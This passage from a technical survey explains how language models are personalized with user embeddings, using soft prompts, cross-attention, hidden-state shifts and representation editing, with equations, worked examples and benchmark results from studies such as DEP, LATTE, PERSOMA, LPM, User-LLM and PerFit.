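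A person's vector can also be learned without an encoder. *Personality Latents* (2026) treats the vector's entries as trainable parameters and adjusts them directly by backpropagating through the language model. Each new person therefore needs some training.

### Differences from other users

A review's vector reflects the thing reviewed as well as the reviewer. If Ana and Cleo review the same war film, their vectors will be similar partly because both reviews mention soldiers and battles. Qiu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization*, remove this shared content by subtraction. Their method, DEP, compares the user's review of item $i$ with reviews of the same item by $m$ other people:

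$$e^{\,i}_{\text{diff}} = e^{\,i}_u - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{\,i}_{u_j}.$$

Suppose the first entry of each vector measures talk of war and the second measures technical detail. If Ana's review is (3, 2) and the other reviews average (3, 0.5), the difference is (0, 1.5). The war content cancels, leaving only how much more technically Ana writes than the average reviewer.

DEP passes both the original vector and the difference through a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to compress each vector into a shorter code with few active entries and reconstruct the vector from that code. A projection then converts each code into a soft-prompt vector, so each past review contributes two. The language model, a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, stays frozen. The prompt also includes the text of the user's past reviews.

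The researchers used each method to generate reviews of Amazon products, then scored them against the users' real reviews with METEOR, a word-overlap measure from 0 to 1 that also counts synonyms.

| | Books | Films and TV | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 0.174 | 0.150 | 0.156 |
| Past reviews in the prompt | 0.210 | 0.170 | 0.173 |
| Text profile that compares the user with others | 0.246 | 0.196 | 0.200 |
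| PPlug | 0.223 | 0.172 | 0.171 |
| DEP without the text of past reviews | 0.223 | 0.187 | 0.185 |
| DEP | 0.316 | 0.238 | 0.236 |

DEP also beat the text profile aided by a 32-billion-weight model, which scored 0.300 on books. But DEP's vectors alone did worse than the text profile in all three categories. The peer comparison, DEP's distinctive idea, raised the books score only from 0.311 to 0.316 when the prompt already contained the user's reviews and the system had their ordinary embeddings. Without the review text, it raised the score from 0.172 to 0.223, so the text and the difference vectors probably carry much of the same information.

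DEP may have scored higher partly because it was trained on Amazon reviews, while the text methods used an ordinary model with no task-specific training. The sparse autoencoder made a modest contribution, as DEP still scored 0.302 on books without it, when the researchers projected the full vectors directly.

### Lasting traits and recent changes

An average of a user's past records can be out of date. *LATTE* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an Amazon reviewer who first wrote poetic impressions of books and later wrote about structure and chronology. A model given an average of this person's reviews produced bland praise, while one given LATTE's estimate of the person's current style wrote about converging storylines and pacing.

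LATTE also subtracts reviews that other people wrote of the same item before the user reviewed it, giving more weight to people whose earlier reviews resemble the user's. Each past review becomes a vector $p_t$ that describes how the user differed from similar people at that time. A small recurrent network processes these vectors in order and predicts the next one. Training compares this prediction with the vector of the user's actual next review. A separately trained network then converts the prediction into a single soft-prompt vector for a frozen Llama 3.1 model.

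The paper uses a simple model to show when order matters. Suppose a user's vector moves by a fixed amount $g$ with each review, and random noise with total variance $D$ blurs every observation. After $T-1$ reviews, the expected squared errors in estimating the user's next average position are

$$\underbrace{\frac{T^2}{4}\|g\|^2 + \frac{D}{T-1}}_{\text{average of all reviews}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \underbrace{\|g\|^2 + D}_{\text{latest review only}}.$$

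Averaging a user's past reviews gives a less noisy estimate than using only the latest one, but the average lags further behind changes in the user's style. With nine past reviews, the average is more accurate as long as the style changes slowly enough that $\|g\|^2$ is below $D/27$. A network that takes the whole sequence of reviews can reduce both the noise and the lag.

The results fit this account. Li, Yang and colleagues scored the generated reviews with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words, gaps allowed, that a generated review shares with the real one. Averaging the raw review vectors scored 0.219, averaging the peer-adjusted vectors scored 0.240, and LATTE's forecast scored 0.259. Peer adjustment and forecasting each accounted for about half of LATTE's gain over the raw average. The latest peer-adjusted vector alone scored 0.222. A PERSOMA-style encoder with 16 vectors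 scored 0.245, and a text summary scored 0.214, although the summary, like the text baselines compared with DEP, had no trained parts.

Better forecasts would add little. When the researchers replaced the forecast for books with the vector of the user's actual next review, which a real system would not have, ROUGE-L rose only from 0.265 to 0.274. Training the forecasting model separately mattered much more. When the researchers trained everything together on the language model's error, ROUGE-L fell to 0.215 and different users' vectors became nearly identical.

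LATTE doesn't store lasting traits separately from recent changes, since its one vector estimates the user's current state. The system that Cao and colleagues built, TAP-PER, does have two parts. The first is a table entry of eight vectors for each user, which stays the same from request to request. The second comes from an encoder that weighs all the user's past records by relevance and age. It gives record $j$ a relevance score $s_j$ and then a weight proportional to

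$$\frac{e^{s_j}}{(1+a_j)^{p}\,(1+b_j)^{q}},$$

where $a_j$ is the record's age and $b_j$ is its distance from the request in the order of the user's history. Training sets the exponents $p$ and $q$. If $p$ is 1, the age term gives a record that is nine time units old a tenth of the weight of an equally relevant new one. The system adds the two parts together and places the result before the request.

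Cao and colleagues tested the parts separately on LaMP.

| | Neither part | Record part only | Lasting part only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing film tags, accuracy | 59.5% | 65.7% | 73.3% | 75.1% |
| Predicting product ratings, average error in stars | 0.286 | 0.188 | 0.241 | 0.170 |

The lasting part mattered more for film tags, and the record part for ratings. Removing both age terms lowered the film accuracy from 75.1% to 71.4%, so recency helped in addition to relevance. The split between lasting and recent preferences isn't exact. The lasting part can't change with the request, but the training loss doesn't prevent it from learning a passing interest, and the record part can still use old records that are relevant.

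*Long-Term Embeddings for Balanced Personalization* (2026) describes a shopping recommender that separates long-term from recent activity. The long-term vector averages a customer's activity between about a year and two months earlier, and a transformer handles recent activity. A plain average worked better than one that gave newer events more weight, possibly because the transformer already captured recent activity.

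### New users with one, five or fifty records

An encoder has no input for a user with no records, so the shopping recommender uses a vector of zeros, and Li, Zhou and colleagues use their generic embedding.

In DEP's tests, output quality rose most with the first user record, and later records added progressively less. But the first record also put an example of the user's writing in the prompt, so the embedding may not account for most of that initial gain.

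In a cleaner test, Cao and colleagues trained TAP-PER on half the users and tested it on the other half, with the lasting part set to zero. The record part alone raised film-tag accuracy from 60.7% to 62.7%, and the number of records available made little difference. For research paper titles, however, more records raised ROUGE-L from 0.504 to 0.540. The researchers warn that fitting the lasting part to one or two examples can be unstable, and suggest adding it once a user has enough history.

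With only five records per user, text works at least as well as an embedding. When both used the five most recent films, PERSOMA scored 0.278 and text scored 0.285. With five films chosen at random from each user's history, PERSOMA scored 0.265 and text scored 0.320. Hebert and colleagues accept that text may be preferable for short histories.

PERSOMA scored about twice as high with 50 records as with five. Written out as text, those 50 records take up 16,000 tokens, which was more than PaLM 2 could accept. A current model that accepts a million tokens could easily fit them, so the main advantage of embeddings at this length is now that they require less computation. PERSOMA needs about 130 input vectors for the same 50 films.

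More elaborate encoders also help more when users have longer histories. LATTE's lead over the average of peer-adjusted vectors was 0.012 for users with 8 to 15 past reviews and 0.024 for those with at least 32. Its tests are weak evidence about ordinary users, because the requirements for past reviews and comparable peers excluded more than three-quarters of Amazon reviewers. For new users, LATTE uses recent text or a simple average instead.

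### What compression loses

Compressing a long history into a few vectors can discard useful information. With 50 films, PERSOMA scored 0.569 using one vector per film but 0.371 using the Perceiver's 20 vectors. With five films, the Perceiver had more vectors than films and scored only 0.022 lower than one vector per film. Compression is therefore a likely cause of most of the gap at 50 films.

Names and exact wording are also hard to preserve in an embedding. When Ning and colleagues gave the language model the ten most recent events as text alongside the embeddings, its accuracy in predicting the next film rose from 5.5% to 5.9%. For local businesses on Google, accuracy rose from 1.5% to 2.1%, the same as with the text alone. DEP's heavy reliance on the text of past reviews suggests the same limitation.

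More detail in the input doesn't necessarily help, because the encoder has to fit it into the same number of vectors. With five films, PERSOMA scored 0.303 from titles and ratings alone, but 0.250 with descriptions added. It also did much worse with less popular films, with an F1 of 0.329 for 50 films from outside the most popular tenth, compared with 0.593 for each user's 50 most popular films. The researchers suggest that the language model's training data contained little about obscure films. If so, people with unusual tastes get less informative embeddings even when they supply as many records as other users.

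Averaging loses the connections between a person's habits. Suppose Ana writes short reviews of thrillers and long reviews of poetry, while Ben writes medium-length reviews of both. Their average vectors could be identical. PPlug can reduce this problem because it gives more weight to Ana's thriller reviews when the request is about a thriller, but it then has to compute a new embedding for each request.

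## Feeding the embedding in as part of the input

The simplest way to give a language model a user embedding is to put it in the prompt as if it were a word, which doesn't require changing the model's design. PPlug, PERSOMA, TAP-PER and the preference-trained system of Li, Zhou and colleagues all do this.

Suppose Ana's embedding $e_u$ has 120 numbers and the language model uses vectors of 4,096. The system projects the embedding to the larger size and places the result before the token embeddings $E(x_1), \dots, E(x_T)$ of Ana's question:

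$$p = \text{Proj}(e_u), \qquad \text{input} = [\,p;\ E(x_1);\ \dots;\ E(x_T)\,].$$

To make ten soft tokens, the projection produces 40,960 numbers and the system cuts them into ten vectors.

In each layer, the model computes a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ at every position $j$, including position 0, which holds the soft token. The token at position $t$ computes a query $q_t$, compares it with the keys and takes in a weighted sum of the values:

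$$\sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{tj}\, v_j, \qquad \alpha_{tj} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. Every token of the question and the answer can therefore draw on $v_0$, which comes from Ana's embedding. If training has worked, $v_0$ pushes the hidden states towards a short answer without formulas.

### Training the projection through a frozen model

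Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, trained soft prompts for tasks rather than for people. They computed gradients through all of T5, a Google language model, but changed only the soft prompt. For the version of T5 with 11 billion weights, a soft prompt of five tokens contained only 20,480 numbers.

With a user embedding, the gradient goes one step further back. Backpropagation through the frozen layers gives the effect of each entry of $p$ on the loss $\ell$, the model's error in predicting the user's real text, and the chain rule carries this into the projection's weights $W$:

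$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial p}\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial W}.$$

Suppose a weight $w$ multiplies an entry of 0.5 in Ana's embedding. If raising the matching entry of $p$ by 0.01 would lower the loss by 0.002, the gradient for that entry is −0.2, and the gradient for $w$ is −0.2 × 0.5 = −0.1. With a learning rate of 0.1, training raises $w$ by 0.01, which raises the entry of Ana's soft token by 0.005. Ben's embedding passes through the same projection, so if his entry is −0.5, the same entry of his soft token falls by 0.005, although the training example was Ana's.

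*Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) describes a variant with even fewer numbers per user. All users share one set of soft tokens $p_1, \dots, p_m$, and an encoder gives each user $m$ numbers $z_1, \dots, z_m$ that scale them, so Ana's prompt is $[z_1 p_1; \dots; z_m p_m]$.

### Prefixes at every layer

*Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) inserts learned vectors at every layer instead of only at the input. With a soft prompt, the frozen model computes the later layers' keys and values from the learned input vectors, whereas prefix-tuning learns those keys and values directly. This gives more control over the model but requires more learned numbers. In the eight-billion-weight Llama model, ten soft tokens at the input take 40,960 numbers, while ten prefix positions take about 655,000, since each of the 32 layers needs a key and a value of 1,024 numbers per position.

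Li and Liang suggested training a separate prefix for each user on only that user's data, so that no user's data would affect another's prefix. But this would give up the main advantage of a shared projection, which is that it can learn from similar users.

The names of these methods don't reliably indicate how they work. Embedding-to-Prefix and TAP-PER both call their vectors prefixes but insert them only at the input.

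### Spotify's single soft token

Embedding-to-Prefix starts from an embedding that a recommender has already learned. Huber, Fazelnia and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding-to-Prefix*, a group at Spotify, convert it into one soft token with a two-layer projection:

$$p = \text{LayerNorm}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_1 e_u)\big)\,W_2 + b.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, LayerNorm rescales the result, and $W_2$ maps it to the language model's width. Training adjusts only these weights. The language models were versions of Llama. The paper's main text lists three billion weights for all of them, but its appendix lists one billion for podcasts and eight billion for music.

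The researchers justify using a single token partly by citing Lester and colleagues' results. However, while the 11-billion-weight model in those experiments did well with one soft token, most of the smaller models needed more. Cao and colleagues tried between 2 and 32 soft tokens with an eight-billion-weight model and settled on eight, because shorter prompts captured users less well.

Huber and colleagues tested the method on four tasks. In Persona-Chat, the model predicts the next reply of a person playing an assigned character, and the embedding encodes a description of that character. In PENS, the model writes news headlines for readers whose embeddings encode headlines they have clicked. The other two tasks, generating playlists for requests such as "upbeat songs for coding" and predicting the next podcast episode, use Spotify's 120-number embeddings of listening behaviour. As a control,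 the researchers also gave the model the embedding of a randomly chosen user.

| | No user information | Random user's embedding | Right user's embedding | Text profile | Text profile and embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona-Chat, perplexity (lower is better) | 45.40 | 26.56 | 24.67 | 30.00 | |
| PENS, ROUGE-L | 14.66 | 14.79 | 16.75 | | |
| Music, predicted engagement | Baseline | +5.0% | +12.9% | | |
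| Podcasts, right episode among 30 | Baseline | +0.7% | +2.2% | +10.3% | +13.7% |

On Persona-Chat, a random embedding produced 91% of the improvement, so most of the gain came from the projection learning what replies in this dataset look like, rather than from anything about the particular character. The lead over the text profile is also hard to credit to personalization, since the text condition had no trained parts and even the wrong character's embedding beat it. PENS is much better evidence for the method, because the random embedding hardly helped there and nearly all the gain depended on having the right reader's embedding.

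The music figure is a forecast from a classifier trained on past behaviour, which estimated whether each listener would save the playlist. The conference abstract of *Embedding‑to‑Prefix* reports the result as a 12.9% improvement in user engagement, without mentioning that a classifier predicted it.

For podcasts, 41 tokens of text about the listener's top artists and basic demographics helped far more than the soft token. Adding the soft token to that text still improved the hit rate by about 3%, so the embedding contained useful information missing from the text.

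Spotify has since run a live test of a related system, GLIDE, which suggests podcasts outside a listener's usual shows. *Deploying Semantic ID-based Generative Retrieval for Large-Scale Podcast Discovery at Spotify* (D'Amico, De Nadai and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which is built on a one-billion-weight Llama model. The prompt combines recent episodes, a few facts in words, an instruction and one soft token made from the listener's long-term embedding. The researchers train the language model together with the projection rather than keeping it frozen.

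In a 21-day randomized test, Spotify added GLIDE's suggestions to those of its existing system for one group of listeners. That group streamed 5.4% more from shows they didn't regularly play, and 14.3% more from shows that were new to them. No group received GLIDE without the soft token, so the test can't show how much the user embedding contributed. An offline comparison tested this more directly, using a version with text about the episodes but no soft token. GLIDE's recall was about 4% higher than that version's overall and 10% higher for shows the listener had never played. For shows the listener had tried before, recall was 3% higher but the ranking was slightly worse.

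### A different soft prompt for each question

A fixed soft token is the same whether Ana asks about mortgages or films. *Latent Personal Memory* (Das, Amballa and colleagues, 2026) describes LPM, a Samsung Research system that stores more about each user and draws on it according to the question. In one of the paper's two experiments, each user has eight groups of 32 slots of 256 numbers each, or 65,536 numbers in total.

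A small frozen network turns the question $x$ into a vector $\epsilon(x)$. For each group $h$, the system compares this vector with the user's slots $M_{u,h}$ and takes a weighted average of them:

$$\tilde p_h = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{W_{Q,h}\,\epsilon(x)\,\big(W_{K,h} M_{u,h}\big)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) W_{V,h} M_{u,h}.$$

Another small network turns each average into a soft token, so eight groups give eight soft tokens. The formula is cross-attention, but it runs before the language model, whose layers are unchanged.

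To train the slots, Das and colleagues split each user's history into chunks of 64 tokens. They use one chunk to select the soft tokens, which the frozen model then uses to predict the next chunk. They use the prediction error to update that user's slots after every chunk, and they update the networks shared by all users once per pass through everyone's data. This training needs only the users' histories, without sample questions or answers.

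The researchers used two benchmarks. PersonaMem has 589 multiple-choice questions about 20 users with histories of around 32,000 tokens. LoCoMo has 1,540 open questions about long conversations between two people, and a version of GPT-5 marked the answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights.

| | PersonaMem | LoCoMo |
|---|---|---|
| Full history in the prompt | 53.3 | 71.1 |
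| Retrieved passages in the prompt | 44.5 | 51.4 |
| LPM | 48.2 | 33.3 |
| Private LoRA | 44.3 | 33.1 |
| Embedding-to-Prefix with eight soft tokens | 40.8 | |
| Prompt tuning, one fixed soft prompt per user | 31.2 | 31.9 |

The abstract reports gains on PersonaMem of up to 8.8% over LoRA and 54.4% over prompt tuning. These are relative gains, equal to 3.9 and 17 percentage points. The gain over LoRA is 23 of 589 questions.

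LPM did best on questions about patterns. On questions about why a user's preferences had changed, it was right 80.8% of the time, compared with 81.8% for the full history. It was much worse at recalling facts the user had shared, scoring 35.6% compared with 52.7% for retrieved passages. LoCoMo consists largely of such facts, which probably explains why LPM scored less than half as high as the full history on it. In one case it dated a 7 May 2023 visit to June, and in another it recalled that a man had owned a Prius but not that he had owned two.

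It also did badly at suggesting new ideas, choosing the right answer from four options 3.2% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Accuracy with the full history was only 6.5%, so compression can't be the main reason for the poor results.

With histories of 128,000 tokens, the ranking on PersonaMem reversed, and using the full history gave accuracy 14.5% below LPM's. The gap might be smaller with a model that handles long inputs better than Qwen3-8B.

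The paper also claims that LPM matches LoRA on LoCoMo with 0.65 million trainable parameters, about 120 times fewer than LoRA. But the settings listed for that experiment (64 groups of 32 slots, with 1,024 numbers per slot) imply about 2.1 million numbers per user, before counting the shared networks.

### What ten soft tokens save

Suppose a user's history is 2,500 tokens long and their question is 100 tokens. If a system replaces the history with ten soft tokens, the model processes 110 tokens before it starts to answer, instead of 2,600. At roughly two arithmetic operations per weight per token, an eight-billion-weight model needs about 1.8 trillion operations to process them, instead of 42 trillion.

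The model also keeps every token's keys and values in memory, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new word. In Qwen3-8B, each of the 36 layers stores a key and a value of 1,024 numbers, at two bytes per number:

$$36 \times 2 \times 1{,}024 \times 2 = 147{,}456 \text{ bytes per token},$$

or about 0.14 megabytes. The history therefore fills about 352 megabytes of this cache, and the ten soft tokens fill 1.4.

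Measurements by Das and colleagues fit this arithmetic. A system whose prompts averaged 2,524 tokens, including passages from a text memory, used 355 megabytes of cache and took 1.67 seconds per question. LPM, with 412 tokens, took 0.88 seconds. Time fell by a smaller proportion than tokens did because writing the answer takes time too. Peak memory was about 16.2 gigabytes for both, because the model's weights take up nearly all of it. The smaller cache matters when one machine serves many people at once. For 1,000 simultaneous users, the histories would need about 350 gigabytes and the soft tokens 1.4.

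Some of the computation moves to training, before anyone asks a question. LPM's training for PersonaMem took 2.16 hours on one graphics processor, or about six and a half minutes per user. Soft prompts can also interfere with caching, because a system can't reuse the keys and values it computed for a prompt once it has inserted a soft prompt in front (*Not All Is Lost*, 2026). GLIDE's soft token comes after the general instructions, so a server could in principle still share the cache for those instructions.

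### Where soft prompts fall short

A soft token at the front of the input can't attend to anything after it, so its keys and values are the same for every question. The question can change only how much weight each attention head (one of several attention calculations that run in parallel in a layer) gives the token. With one soft token, a head can take in more or less of a single fixed vector, but it can't pick out Ana's taste in explanations and leave out her taste in films. A text profile is fixed too, but it has hundreds of tokens, and the model can give more weight to the ones relevant to the question.

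LPM, PPlug and TAP-PER avoid this by computing soft tokens for each question, which can require little extra computation. Cao and colleagues report that TAP-PER takes about one millisecond to build its soft prompt from 1,000 records, while the language model takes 108 milliseconds to process a 1,024-token prompt. The 17-point gap between LPM and prompt tuning suggests that tailoring the tokens to each question helps a good deal, although part of the gap may arise because LPM, unlike prompt tuning, shares a network across users.

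Leaving the language model completely frozen limits what a soft prompt can do. When Cao and colleagues removed the LoRA that all users share in TAP-PER, accuracy fell from 75.1% to 70.2% on film tagging and from 73.2% to 65.9% on choosing citations. The latter is barely above the 64.2% that the model reached with no user information.

A projection also works only for the two systems it connects. A replacement language model may use vectors of a different size, and even if the size is the same, its layers will respond to them differently. Developers can't use soft prompts at all with a model whose interface accepts only text. Changes to the user embeddings can also break a projection. Huber and colleagues expect a projection to cope with gradual drift and to need retraining only after a substantial shift, but they didn't test this. According to Verma, in *Personalization in the Era of LLMs*,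 Spotify recomputes its embeddings for more than a billion users every day and has been moving to a new kind of network to produce them. A projection trained on the old network's vectors would probably be useless with the new ones.

Nobody can read the vectors, either. Lester and colleagues looked for the real words closest to their learned soft prompts. When they had started training from the names of the possible answers, those names often remained among the closest words, but otherwise they could not interpret the prompts. Das and colleagues call LPM's slots interpretable for two reasons. Each user's slots form a separate cluster, and when Claude compared the histories of four users, the one whose slots lay farthest from the others also seemed the least similar. This is evidence that the slots differ meaningfully between people, but Ana still can't tell from it what hers contain. Spotify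 already uses a soft token to recommend podcast episodes, according to Verma, but it has a separate Taste Profile in ordinary words that listeners can read and correct.

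## Feeding the embedding into the model's internal layers

A soft prompt enters a language model at the input layer, and each layer processes it as it would a word. Developers who can change the model can also use the user's embedding to shift the hidden states or adjust the weights, or they can let the layers attend to the user's vectors.

### Looking up the user's vectors

Ning and colleagues based User-LLM on systems that feed images into language models. Their encoder turns a user's log into vectors $e_1, \dots, e_L$, one for each event. In a cross-attention layer, the hidden state $h_t$ of each token takes in a weighted sum of these vectors:

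$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \sum_{j=1}^{L} \alpha_{tj}\, W_V e_j.$$

The weights $\alpha_{tj}$ are calculated as in ordinary attention, except that the keys and the values $W_V e_j$ come from the user's vectors. Suppose Ana's log has two events, and the query from a token in her question scores 2 against the first event's key and 0 against the second's. The first event then gets a weight of 88% and the second 12%. A different question could reverse the weights.

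In a soft prompt, Ana's vectors share attention weights with the words of her question. Cross-attention gives her vectors separate weights that always add up to one, so every token receives some information about her. It also processes her vectors with its own matrices, whereas a frozen model processes soft tokens with matrices trained on words. The vectors can also stay small, at 128 numbers each, instead of matching the language model's width.

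New layers with untrained weights would disturb a model that already works. One version of User-LLM avoids this by multiplying the cross-attention output in layer $\ell$ by a gate:

$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \tanh(a_\ell)\,\text{CrossAttn}(h_t, e_1, \dots, e_L).$$

The number $a_\ell$ starts at zero, and $\tanh(0) = 0$, so at first the model behaves exactly as it did before. If training raises $a_\ell$ to 0.5, the gate multiplies the cross-attention output by about 0.46.

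The researchers used gates to study which layers use the embedding, but their main results come from a version without gates. In tests of predicting the next item, the upper layers had larger gates than the lower ones on all three datasets. The researchers suggest this is because upper layers deal with meaning, and user embeddings mostly contain semantic information, such as interests. Gate size is only a rough guide to influence, though, because the vectors that the gates multiply may also differ in size between layers.

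### Cross-attention against soft prompts and text

The table compares three ways of giving the same small PaLM 2 model 50 events from a user's history. The researchers trained the language model in all three cases. The percentages are the share of users for whom the first answer was right, and the review scores are ROUGE scores.

| | Events as text | Soft prompt | Cross-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
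| MovieLens, next film | 4.9% | 4.7% | 5.5% |
| MovieLens, favorite genre | 78.7% | 78.7% | 78.7% |
| Google reviews, next place | 2.1% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| Google reviews, favorite category | 74.1% | 82.2% | 86.2% |
| Google reviews, writing a review | 10.20 | 9.06 | 11.72 |
| Amazon, next product | 3.4% | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| Amazon, favorite category | 88.5% | 89.4% | 89.0% |
| Amazon, writing a review | 22.82 | 25.80 | 26.38 |

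Cross-attention beat text on six of the eight tasks, while the soft prompt beat text on three, although both used embeddings from the same kind of encoder. The soft prompt was slightly better than cross-attention at predicting a user's favorite Amazon category, but much worse at writing Google reviews. It is unclear from the paper whether both versions had the same number of user vectors, so where the embedding enters the model may not explain the whole difference.

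Cross-attention did worse than text on only one task, predicting the next place a Google reviewer would visit. On the measure the paper emphasizes, the right place was among the model's top five answers 5.2% of the time with cross-attention and 5.7% with text.

The reviews in these tests are often only a few words long. One Amazon user reviewed an aerobics video with "Save Your Money." The model wrote "Terrible Waste of Time" with the embedding and "Aerobic Workout" without it, so the embedding evidently captured something about this user's harshness. For a Google user who had reviewed a Home Depot in Spanish, the personalized model wrote a complaint in Spanish and included the label that Google adds to translated reviews. Matching that label raises the ROUGE score, so some of the gain on Google reviews may come from predicting a user's language rather than their opinions.

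Cross-attention also worked when the researchers froze the language model and trained only the encoder and projection. Accuracy fell from 5.5% to 5.0% in predicting the next film and from 86.2% to 84.4% in predicting the favorite Google category, while the Google review score stayed about the same. Compressing the 50 user vectors to 16 barely affected the results on MovieLens.

User-LLM's lead over giving the model the history as text grew with the length of the history. At predicting the next film, User-LLM did 1.10 times as well with 50 films and 1.49 times as well with 200. But both methods had the same computing budget for training, and processing 200 films as text takes far more computation per example, so the text version presumably trained on fewer examples.

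### Where the 78-fold saving comes from

The paper's abstract reports "inference speedups of up to 78.1X", but the figure comes from a formula rather than a stopwatch. Ning and colleagues use a standard estimate that training a model with $N$ weights on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations. A history of 200 films takes 2,500 tokens as text. With User-LLM, the language model's input is 32 tokens however long the history is, as Ning and colleagues also explain in Google's summary of the work. If the model, the number of training steps and the number of examples per step are the same, everything but the input length cancels:

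$$\frac{6N \times 2{,}500}{6N \times 32} = 78.1.$$

Histories of 50 and 100 films give ratios of 21.9 and 42.2 in the same way.

The estimate leaves out the encoder and the network that compresses its output. This omission is probably small, since the encoder has only about 1.2 million weights by the usual rule of thumb. The estimate also leaves out the time the model spends writing its answer, which matters more for speed. That time is why cutting the input to a sixth only roughly halved the response time of Latent Personal Memory. The ratio of 78 is therefore a reasonable estimate of the saving in processing the input, but users would see a much smaller speedup.

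### Adding a shift to the hidden states

Cross-attention computes what to add to each hidden state from a set of user vectors. A simpler approach is to learn the change itself. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PerFit*, first measured how information about a user moves the hidden states of Llama 2, a model with seven billion weights. They ran each user's requests twice, once alone and once with relevant records from that user's history in front. They then took the hidden state of the last token in a middle layer, averaged it over the user's requests, and subtracted one average from the other:

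$$v_u = \text{mean}\big(h_{\text{with records}}\big) - \text{mean}\big(h_{\text{alone}}\big).$$

Each vector $v_u$ has 4,096 entries, but the users' vectors lay close to a space with far fewer dimensions. Three directions accounted for 90% of their variation in a film-tagging task, compared with 40 for writing titles of academic papers and 167 for news headlines. The vectors also had a large component in common, which Liu and colleagues call the collective shift. They call the remainder of each vector the personalized shift.

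The low number of directions is weaker evidence about personal taste than it seems. The collective shift is large and points in one direction, so it can account for much of the total without distinguishing one user from another. It may also reflect the effect of seeing any solved example of the task. Random text of the same length moved the hidden states much less, which rules out length as the explanation, but another user's records would have been a more informative control. In the paper-title task, the ten users farthest from the collective shift had missing or broken abstracts, not unusual tastes.

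PerFit learns the two shifts in separate stages. Each stage changes a hidden state $x$ according to

$$\phi(x) = x + R^\top\big(Wx + b - Rx\big).$$

The $r$ rows of the matrix $R$ specify perpendicular directions. $Rx$ gives the hidden state's coordinates along those directions. The formula replaces these coordinates with $Wx + b$ and leaves the rest of the hidden state unchanged. For example, suppose $x = (2, 5, -1)$ and $R$ picks out only the first entry. If $Wx + b = 3$, the result is $(3, 5, -1)$.

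PerFit first trains one set of matrices on many users' data to learn the collective shift, then trains a small additional set for each person. Ana's hidden state becomes $\phi_{\text{Ana}}(\phi_{\text{all}}(x))$. In the main experiments, PerFit makes this change in one to three layers, and only for a few tokens at the start or end of the prompt.

This is closer to a tiny private module than to a user embedding, because no shared network interprets Ana's numbers. It needs far fewer numbers than a private LoRA. For film tags, the personal part uses $r = 4$ in two layers, or about 65,500 numbers, compared with 4.2 million for the private LoRA in the same test. The paper reports an average reduction of 92.3% across six datasets. The personal part, which a service would have to store for each user, is 81% to 98% smaller.

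### PerFit on six datasets

The six datasets come from LaMP. The main competing method, OPPU, trains a LoRA on many users and then a private LoRA for each test user. The table also includes results for each method's shared stage alone, where the paper reports them.

| | Shared LoRA | Shared and private LoRAs | PerFit, collective shift only | PerFit, both shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News categories, accuracy | 78.7% | 81.0% | 79.2% | 81.8% |
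| Film tags, accuracy | 47.8% | 60.0% | 46.6% | 63.0% |
| Product ratings, average error in stars | 0.223 | 0.179 | | 0.179 |
| News headlines, ROUGE-L | 0.167 | 0.171 | 0.169 | 0.186 |
| Paper titles, ROUGE-L | 0.415 | 0.442 | | 0.451 |
| Tweets, ROUGE-L | 0.474 | 0.483 | 0.450 | 0.472 |

PerFit matched or beat the pair of LoRAs on every dataset except tweets, where even the shared LoRA alone slightly outperformed it. The personal shift helped by far the most with film tags, adding 16.4 percentage points. People apply tags such as "thought-provoking" differently, so predicting a tag depends heavily on knowing who is applying it.

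The evidence comes only from people with a lot of data, because the test users were the roughly 100 people with the longest histories in each dataset (49 for news categories). Each one needed a separate training run. PerFit did perform well when the first stage had data from few other people. With only ten, it reached 53.5% on film tags, compared with 16.8% for the pair of LoRAs.

Liu and colleagues argue that LoRA is poorly suited to this job because its effect on a hidden state depends on the input, so it can't produce a constant shift. But PerFit's shift also depends on the input, through $Wx$ and $Rx$. When they replaced the collective shift with a LoRA across all layers and kept the personal shifts, the score for tweets rose from 0.472 to 0.515 and film-tag accuracy from 63.0% to 64.0%. The advantage of shifts is that they are smaller than LoRA, which matters most for the personal shifts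 because they have to be stored for every user.

PerFit worked best around the fifth to the tenth of 32 layers, whereas User-LLM's gates were larger in the upper layers. This difference may reflect which tokens each system can change. User-LLM can add information to every token, including those of the answer. PerFit changes only some of the prompt's tokens, and the answer can draw on those changes only through attention in later layers, few of which remain after a late intervention. With the intervention in the last layer, PerFit's ROUGE-1 score for headlines was 0.031, compared with 0.030 for Llama 2 without personalization. The late intervention probably did little harm but had almost no way to affect the answer.

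### Editing hidden states without training

Representation editing can also start from examples that the language model writes itself. *Personalize Your LLM* (Zhang, Adila et al., 2025) describes Chameleon, a method that requires no model training. Chameleon prompts the model to describe a user's preferences from a few past records, and to describe a neutral style. The model then answers the same requests twice, once following the user's preferences and once in the neutral style. From these pairs, Chameleon computes a personal direction $\theta^P$ and an impersonal direction $\theta^N$ in selected layers.

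For each new request, it doubles the hidden state's component along $\theta^P$ and then removes the component along $\theta^N$:

$$x' = x + \frac{x \cdot \theta^P}{\theta^P \cdot \theta^P}\,\theta^P, \qquad x'' = x' - \frac{x' \cdot \theta^N}{\theta^N \cdot \theta^N}\,\theta^N.$$

With Mistral, a model with seven billion weights, accuracy on film tags rose from 19.8% to 39.6%. But pooling many users' examples to find one pair of directions worked better than using a single user's examples. Pooled directions are the same for every user, which means much of the gain can't come from encoding individual tastes. The directions may instead make the model rely more on the user's records, which are also in the prompt. PerFit's personal shifts are better evidence that an internal change can encode one person's preferences, although they require training for each user.

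### Adjusting shared weights

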